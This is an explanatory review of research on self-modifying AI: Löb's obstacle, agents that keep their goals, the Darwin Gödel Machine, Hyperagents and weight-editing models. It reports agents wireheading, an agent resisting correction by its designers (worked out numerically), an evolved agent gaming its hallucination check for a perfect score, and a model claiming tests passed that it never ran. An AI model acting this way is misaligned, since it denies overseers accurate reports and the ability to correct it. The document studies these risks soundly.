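1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", and T can also confirm that it has proved ψ. From these two, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1, T proves □ψ → φ.
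3. But that is just what ψ says, so T proves ψ.
4. T can confirm that proof too, so T proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Suppose an agent A acts only when T proves that the action will achieve its goal. A is considering building B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same T. A can easily show that B will take an action *b* only if T proves "*b* achieves the goal", but A needs to show that *b* really does achieve the goal. Getting from the first statement to the second requires □φ → φ, with "*b* achieves the goal" as φ. If T could prove this step for every possible action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every possible action achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones. A would therefore have to check B's possible actions one at a time. But A wanted B to find good actions that A had not thought of, and once A had checked the actions itself, it would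 no longer need B.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A reader outside the machine can assume this, but the machine can't prove it from those axioms, so it can't use the assumption in its own proofs. This doesn't prevent every rewrite. If a faster searcher only leaves more time for the solver, the machine may well be able to prove that the change is good. If the new searcher uses the extra time to examine more rewrites, the machine has to show that the ones it accepts will be improvements. Löb's theorem rules out the natural argument, which is that they will be improvements because the machine will have proved that they are. Recursive self-improvement depends on this second kind of change.

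### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

The simplest workaround is to let each agent trust a slightly weaker one. If T₀ is the starting system, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons with T₉₉, because it has an axiom that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. But every generation is logically weaker than its parent, and the hundredth successor, which reasons with T₀, can't approve any more successors this way. Starting with a higher number postpones this limit, and there are ways of choosing the number later, but an agent still can't approve a successor as strong as itself. People seem able to think about improving their own reasoning without using up a fixed number of steps, which suggests that the scheme leaves something out.

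Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle in simple settings. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it reasons with probabilities.

Reasoning with probabilities may also avoid the obstacle, because Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent can be 99% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without proving it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, though he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

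These results need assumptions about how well an agent knows its own future choices. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax one of them by allowing the agent to be wrong, by up to some amount ε, about what its later self will find best. The error carries through to the final result without growing, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. But according to the notes, the obstacle never goes away unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, in every situation its changes might lead to. This is a demanding requirement because the agent's successor is supposed to be cleverer than the agent.

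When a system relies on probability instead of proof, the risk of a mistake accumulates with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 rewrites in a row are all safe is about 37%. This is the best argument for wanting proofs, at least for a system that changes itself often and without supervision. The argument is much weaker for a system that changes itself twice a year, with people checking the result.

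A designer can also give up full self-reference by keeping the proof searcher fixed and allowing rewrites only to the solver. The machine then never has to approve a new proof searcher, so Löb's theorem hardly matters. But it also can't improve its original searcher by replacing it, which was the main advantage Schmidhuber claimed for his machine over earlier methods.

### Why a system might keep its goals

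A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. People often asked Schmidhuber whether it could switch to a "bogus" function that gives enormous rewards for nothing. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its current function.

Stephen Omohundro made a more general argument in 2008, about any sufficiently intelligent system that pursues goals. Such a system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal. If it changed that goal, its future self would work towards the new one and probably serve the present one less well. The system will therefore usually avoid changing its goal, even if it has no attachment to the goal or fear of losing it. For example, a system whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to keep that goal, because it will win more games if it does.

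Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, every action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. An agent can therefore make any change to itself at any time. Whether it wants to depends on how it calculates the value *Q* of an action, and the paper compares three ways of doing so:

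- Hedonistic: *Q* = E[ *u*(next) + γ*V*(current policy) ]
- Ignorant: *Q* = E[ *u*(now) + γ*V*(current policy) ]
- Realistic: *Q* = E[ *u*(now) + γ*V*(next policy) ]

In these formulas, *u*(now) is the agent's present utility function and *u*(next) is the one the action would install. *V* is the value of everything that comes afterwards if the agent follows the policy in brackets, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how the changed agent would behave.

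A chess program illustrates the difference. It gets 1 point for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. It wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. Once, before the first game, it can choose to keep its utility function or replace it with one that always returns 1. It plays the first game either way, and the replacement takes effect afterward. The program would then have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win only 10% of its games.

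| Agent | Value it gives to keeping | Value it gives to replacing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent counts the free points it will award itself. The ignorant agent rates both options equally because it expects to keep playing well either way, so it may ruin its play by accident. Only the realistic agent accounts for the fact that the replacement would make it lose games. The hedonistic agent ends up with 1.5 actual wins when it could have had 6.

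Everitt and colleagues prove in general that a hedonistic agent's best policy is always to install a function that gives everything the highest possible score. In their chess example, the agent does this through a bug in the text interface that lets it type a command in place of a move. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score and could be hard to stop. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. EURISKO was not a utility maximizer, but its attempts to edit its own main loop always produced bugs, which shows what can happen when a program changes itself without predicting the result.

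The theorem about realistic agents is the reassuring one. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy it adopts will choose actions just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as its behaviour gets no worse. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and let the agent break ties in any way. The Gödel machine belongs with the realistic agents because its target theorem applies the present utility function to the predicted behaviour of the new program.

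All this assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, which is hard to predict even for professional programmers. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and the agent may behave badly in others. The theorem also doesn't protect the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but it could still tamper with the program that reports who won. EURISKO's rule H59 raised its own worth in a similar way.

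### The same reasoning applied to correction

Suppose the designers of the chess program realize they chose the wrong goal. They wanted a sparring partner that helps beginners learn. A new utility function would make the program one, but it would then win only 30% of its games. The realistic agent judges this proposal by its present function, which counts wins. Accepting the correction after the first game is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 3.3, while carrying on as before is worth 6. The agent will therefore prevent the change if it can do so by giving up less than 2.7 in value.

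Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's resistance to correction is a problem. It resists correction for the same reason it doesn't corrupt itself, because it judges the future by its present goal. This is harmless if the goal is right, but they point out that safety against self-modification is little help if the original utility function is bad. The agent lacks corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They state the problem but don't model it, since in their formal setting only the agent can change its utility function.

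Self-modification can also interfere with learning. One way of giving an AI system good values is to let it start with a rough utility function and revise it as it finds out what people want. If each revision replaces the function, a realistic agent will want to stop revising, because every later version is a mistake by its present function. An agent may also need to explore by trying unpromising actions now and then, in case its picture of the world is wrong. These trials usually lower its expected utility, so it may remove the habit from its own code. A designer can give the agent a reason to keep learning about values by making the uncertainty part of a single unchanging goal, such as "do what people turn out to want, as far as the evidence shows". But the designer must then define what counts as evidence, and if that definition is wrong, the agent will resist having it corrected.

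It is unclear whether any of this describes present AI systems. A language model has no explicit utility function to inspect and defend, and the self-revising agents in recent experiments became less safe as they changed, which is not what one would expect if they were guarding their goals. Everitt and colleagues would reply that their model describes a limit that more intelligent systems may approach, and that agents which can't foresee the effects of their changes should drift, as their ignorant agent does. Both points are reasonable, but the reply also implies a worrying pattern in which a system gets better at preserving its goals as it gets better at predicting itself. A mistaken goal would then need to be corrected early, while the system is still bad at preserving it.

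## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, which rewrite their own agent code

The Darwin Gödel Machine shares the aim of Schmidhuber's design but drops the requirement for proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI agent will help. For example, a tool that runs tests better on one kind of project may confuse the agent when it works on another. Their system therefore tests each new version of the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks.

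EURISKO also judged its rules by their results, but Lenat had to weed out bad rules by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark to weed out bad changes, and no person approves individual changes.

The system rewrites only its agent code, which here includes the prompts, and leaves the language model's weights frozen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to agent code as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself.

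### One round of the algorithm

The starting agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The system puts this agent in an archive and then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show a record of one of the parent's failures to a language model, which proposes one improvement.
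3. Have the parent carry out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on the benchmark.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children still has a weight of about 0.05, so the system may choose it much later.

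The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but according to an appendix a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads them. It is given the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the fix the agent tried, and the hidden tests that the fix should have passed. It must propose one improvement that would help on any project, written as a request that a software engineer could carry out. Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, answers to particular tasks could in principle end up in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

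Testing happens in stages to save money. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, a child attempts another 140 tasks if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive.

This acceptance test is far more lenient than Schmidhuber's. A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, and its score affects only how often it is chosen to produce children. This leniency proved useful, since the best agent on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

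Many children fail even this test. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% could still edit code. A broken child wastes only the time and money spent on it, because its parent is still in the archive.

The agents cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmark or the step in which o1 proposes improvements. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because their computing budget was limited. They point out that the procedure is also code, which a coding agent could in principle rewrite.

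### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the changes to the agent's code in both runs and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot ones. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on subsets of SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the subset the system had used for testing, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

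Most programmers would recognise the changes behind these gains. One early version could replace a particular piece of text in a file, whereas its ancestors had to rewrite the whole file, and many later versions descend from it. Other versions made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best one, or took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial ones.

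To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, later versions could not use what they had learned to make further changes. The score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Taken at face value, this means about a third of the full system's gain came from the agents getting better at modifying themselves. Removing the archive, a part of the system that people had written and the agents could not change, did much more damage, leaving a gain of only 3 points.

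These comparisons need some caution because each seems to rest on a single run. The authors report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They estimate that the full system's two-week SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive or one where the starting agent wrote every change. The performance gap might have been narrower with equal budgets.

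The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. But when the researchers replaced o3-mini in the best Polyglot agent, it barely beat the starting agent, by 33.3% to 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and by 36.8% to 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point are weak evidence. Many of the changes made in the Polyglot run may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

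Transfer between the benchmarks was more encouraging. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### A benchmark in place of a proof

The method assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since modifying agent code is a coding task. But the score depends on which tasks are in the test, and the first 60 SWE-bench tasks came from just two projects, Django and Sphinx.

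Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also tends to overstate how good it is, because some versions score well partly by chance. This may be why the best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks it was selected on but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench Verified comes from tasks that the system had used for selection, so it may be too high for the same reason.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% still has some meaning, because the system used the same frozen model throughout,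 and that model could not have memorized new answers. But when a self-modifying system uses tests that reject correct work to judge its changes, they will sometimes steer it away from a good one.

A side experiment on hallucination in the same paper shows a worse problem. When its input got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes made up a tool's output and wrote that it had used the tool when it had not. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of stopping this. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log free of invented tool use. If it managed that, it could earn up to 1 more for actually using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

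After 150 rounds, the second-best version scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved their records of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting any output from a tool that the agent had not called. The best version got a perfect score by interfering with the check, without solving the problem.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. But hiding or protecting the functions is evidently not enough if they rely on records that the agent's own code produces. The evidence that a check uses has to be kept in the fixed part of the system along with the check. In the hallucination study, people discovered the problem by looking at what the version had changed, because it would have won on score alone.

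### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) around this observation. It evaluates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They estimate this measure, which they call clade metaproductivity, by dividing the number of tasks that all members of the clade have solved by the number they have attempted.

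Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and each of its two children solves 2 of 10. A's clade has solved 9 of 30, or 30%. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its two children solve 6 of 10 each, so its clade has solved 16 of 30, or 53%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A more often because A has the higher score and both have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

### Making the improver editable

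Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that its agents cannot alter the step that reads the logs and proposes a change, which people wrote for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised in November) that this makes the system dependent on a special property of coding. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing its own code. If its task were to write poetry, getting better at that task would not improve its ability to change its code.

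A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The starting meta agent is nearly as simple as possible. It receives the locations of the program and earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works as before, and the rule for choosing parents is nearly the same.

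| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that diagnoses failures and proposes changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Benchmark tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of rounds | Fixed | Fixed |

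A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, answer extraction, memory, logs, error handling and control flow, as well as the number and arrangement of its calls to the model. Each round has a time limit. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the other components fixed for safety, to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They claim to have made more of the system editable.

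### Results on papers and robots

Hyperagents has no procedure designed for coding, but it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. Its median score over five runs on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (95% confidence interval 0.231 to 0.280).

The more interesting tests were outside coding. In the paper-review task, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The agents practised on a reward for walking forward, and their final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered both tasks. The table gives median scores on the final tests over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

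| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
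| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Only about 0.2 of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review was a gain over guessing. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues say this was a failure of the interface and doesn't mean that the underlying model had no ability to judge papers. Once its answers are readable, an agent can score about 0.5 by guessing. For example, one version during the runs accepted 94% of the papers and was still right 52% of the time.

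The human-written reviewer from an earlier project, The AI Scientist-v2, is a better comparison. It scored 0.630. Hyperagents also had a higher median than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task. The experiment does show fairly well that an editable meta agent can work without the hand adaptation that the original system badly needed.

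In robotics, the obvious formula rewards the robot directly for its height. The robot then learns to stand as tall as it can and stay there, which gives a score of 0.348. Jumping gets it higher, but the robot must first crouch, which lowers its body and reduces its reward under this formula. Hyperagents almost always found formulas that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system's formulas often only made it stand tall.

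The logs also show that the meta agents added to their own working methods. One wrote a program to track scores from round to round and created a memory file for its conclusions, although the starting program contained no memory file and no instruction to create one. The file records that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers, at 63%, but rejected too many, and that version 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate. A later change overcorrected and produced the version that accepted nearly everything. The meta agent noted this too and rewrote the prompt with explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

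### Did the agents get better at improving?

Better task scores don't by themselves show that the meta agent has become better at improving task agents. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce *k* new versions of a task agent, and subtract the starting task agent's test score from the best new version's. They used *k* = 50 and a task that none of the agents had worked on before: grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

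The meta agents came from the earlier runs on papers and robots. To pick one from each run, the researchers looked at how much its descendants had improved on it:

*G* = average over descendants of (descendant's score − own score) × 0.6^*d*

Here *d* is the number of generations between the agent and its descendant. If an agent scores 0.30 and its child, grandchild and great-grandchild score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, then *G* is (0.060 + 0.072 + 0.043) ÷ 3, or about 0.058. As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, descendants count for more than the agent's own score. But here early improvements count most, because later ones may have little to do with the original agent.

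The starting meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0–0.130). The meta agents from the earlier runs, together with their task agents, reached 0.630 (0.540–0.630). Transferring the meta agent alone gave 0.620 (0.550–0.660), while transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100 (0.0–0.560). So the benefit came from the meta agent, the part of the program that makes changes. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0.

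This is the best evidence in either paper that a system improved its ability to improve, but the starting task agent again scored 0.0 because it gave no readable answer. Part of the 0.630 therefore measures the ability to notice and fix a formatting problem, which the starting meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 tries.

The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience from papers and robots evidently gave the agents a head start, but it's unclear whether it improved their final scores.

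Another experiment avoided the formatting problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people. The system raised the grader's accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, but somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. This gain of four percentage points is probably a more realistic guide to what the method adds to a competent program.

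Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be because the tasks and scoring were fixed. They compared systems by number of rounds rather than by computation used, and an evolved agent may call the model more often in a round than its ancestors did. They estimate that 100 rounds on the paper and robot tasks used about 84 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

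### Letting the agents choose the parents

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues also let the system edit how it chose parents. It started with random choice, and in each round the newest agent in the archive selected parents using the rule in its own code. The median test score, averaged over the paper and robot tasks, was 0.491 (0.387–0.512), compared with 0.428 (0.407–0.432) for random choice throughout and 0.532 (0.384–0.586) for the researchers' own rule. None of the differences was statistically significant.

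In every run the agents arrived within a few rounds at versions of a well-known rule from statistics, the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each candidate's score, and the bonus shrinks as the candidate has more children:

bonus = *c* × √( ln(*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) )

*N* is the total number of children in the archive, *n* is the number of children the candidate has, and *c* controls how strongly the rule favours candidates with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some explored more widely when progress stalled. The authors suspect that these additions made the rules too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. The language model's training data very likely covered the upper confidence bound, so the agents probably recalled a standard solution rather than discovering one.

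Letting agents edit the selection rule is also riskier than letting them edit their tools, because an agent that chooses the parents could favour itself and its relatives, much as EURISKO's rule H59 raised its own worth. The paper reports no such case, but a rule that gives extra weight to recent agents could have that effect without anyone intending it.

### Safeguards

Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that kept the agents from changing the host computer and limited their time and network access. They also recorded every change so that people could trace a version back through its ancestors. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that they found no harmful or malicious behaviour and did not use the evolved agents for real software development. In the Hyperagents experiments, neither the task agent nor the meta agent had access to the final test tasks.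 "Hyperagents" notes that this keeps the answers from leaking but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it practises on.

These measures limit what a bad version can do while it runs, but they don't stop the system from adopting one, because neither acceptance test in the main experiments measured safety. A change that made an agent better at coding but more careless with files would have entered the archive unless somebody noticed it in the logs. Reading the logs was feasible for runs of 80 or 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues expect that systems like theirs could eventually change much faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may then become strained or infeasible.

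As future work, the 2025 paper mentions an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, whereas *Hyperagents* proposes letting agents modify their evaluation procedures and eventually their hardware. An agent that could rewrite its evaluation could make it easier to pass, and neither paper describes what would check the new evaluation.

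## Language models that edit their own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents rewrite the program around a language model but do not change its weights. Until recently, a model could change its own weights only indirectly, by choosing what a training program should teach it. In November 2026, several groups reported a more direct method, in which a model writes short programs that overwrite some of its weights.

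### Training on notes the model has written

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, changes a model's weights indirectly. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published it in June 2025. Pari told MIT News that they wanted a model that is a bit more human-like and "can keep improving itself".

In one experiment, the model reads a passage and later has to answer questions about it without seeing it again. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model writes a "self-edit", a set of statements that restate the passage or follow from it, sometimes with training settings such as the number of steps. A training program then trains the model on the self-edit, and the model answers the questions. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits, and the system keeps those that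 improved the score and trains the model to write more like them.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. It answered about 33% of the questions correctly without training on the passages, and barely more after training on them. Kazinform's *How MIT’s new AI framework could rethink machine learning* reports that it reached 47% with SEAL, better than similar attempts with the more powerful GPT-4.1. The model chose the lessons, but people wrote the training procedure and the test. Frequent updates can make a model forget what it learned earlier, so the researchers suggested keeping facts that change often in a separate memory.

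### A large model repairs a small one

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) describes changing a model's weights without a training program. The researchers, at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion weights, better at maths without using gradients. A training program uses gradients to determine which way to move each weight. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tripled.

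IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says that Astra worked in Python and could run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. Of the first 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens because the model tended to repeat itself. Astra traced the repetition to two of the model's layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and a particular combination of these numbers, called a direction, was associated with the repetition. Astra weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights.

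On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The share that finished rose by about 60 percentage points and accuracy rose by about 40, so the extra finished answers are more than enough to explain the gain. A control experiment with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, supports this explanation, since that model improved from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) objects that the Qwen model had a looping fault rather than weak maths, and that a good human researcher could have made the same repair. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports the programmer Matthew Honnibal's complaint that the post confuses what a model can do by looking at weights with what it can do when it can also run code. The Qwen repair needed code. *Replicating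 and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites another critic, who found that the maths gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word.

The measured gain seems reproducible under the original settings. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) retested Astra's best edit and found scores of 49.5% on MATH-500 and 66.9% on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. The CSAIL team reported 67.1% on GSM8K.

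It is less clear how often such repairs will work. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the CSAIL team for releasing complete logs but points out that the team's eight experiments vary in strength. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test several models on 42 tasks of this kind and conclude that the best agents can read small networks and write simple ones, but cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

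### A model with access to its own weights

Astra repaired a model far less capable than itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with about 27 billion weights, access to its own weights. The paper opens with Turing's 1947 remark about letting a machine alter its own instructions, but leaves out his reservation.

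A session begins with a diagnosis. The model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems in maths, along with figures for how many ran out of tokens or ended in repetition. At each turn it writes a short explanation and takes one of three actions:

- It runs Python code that reads its weights or replaces some of them.
- It answers practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
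- It reads its own hidden states on texts of its choice.

The model can run code up to 200 times and make up to 20 forward passes, where a batch of up to 512 answers or one round of reading hidden states counts as one pass. The current edit affects only these test runs. The copy of the model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout the session.

The researchers wanted every new weight value to come from the model's own reasoning, so they banned training. The Python session disables gradients and blocks code that computes them, runs a training algorithm, loads a model or uses the network. It also blocks changes to the input and output layers, and changes that multiply a whole block of weights by one number, because that would act like changing the sampling settings.

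To find out whether an edit helps, the model can request a paired test. The original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so that luck in choosing words affects the comparison less. For each problem *i*, the test takes the share of answers the edited version got right, subtracts the share the original got right, and calls the difference *d*ᵢ. With *m* problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are:

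gain = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₘ) ÷ *m*

standard error = √( Σ(*d*ᵢ − gain)² ÷ (*m*(*m* − 1)) )

Suppose the original model and its edited version each answer three problems four times. The original gets 1, 2 and 3 answers right on the three problems, and the edited version gets 3, 4 and 2. The differences in accuracy are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25, so the estimated gain is 0.25. The standard error is also 0.25, so the gain could easily be luck. The model would need to test the edit on more problems to get reliable evidence that it helps.

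At the end, the model either submitted its edit or withdrew it. In the first version of the experiment, it relied only on its own tests to decide. In the second, the researchers' program first tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, but the model still made the final decision.

### An edit along one direction

The researchers supplied a helper function for weakening a direction *u* in the output of a weight matrix *W* by a fraction *α*:

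*W* → *W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*

Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), *u* is (1, 0) and *α* is 0.5. Then *u*ᵀ*W* is (2, 4), and *uu*ᵀ*W* has the rows (2, 4) and (0, 0). The edit subtracts half of this from *W*, leaving the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (6, 4) to (3, 4), so the component along *u* halves and the other stays the same. In a real model, *u* has thousands of entries, and usually many are nonzero, so the edit changes many rows a little.

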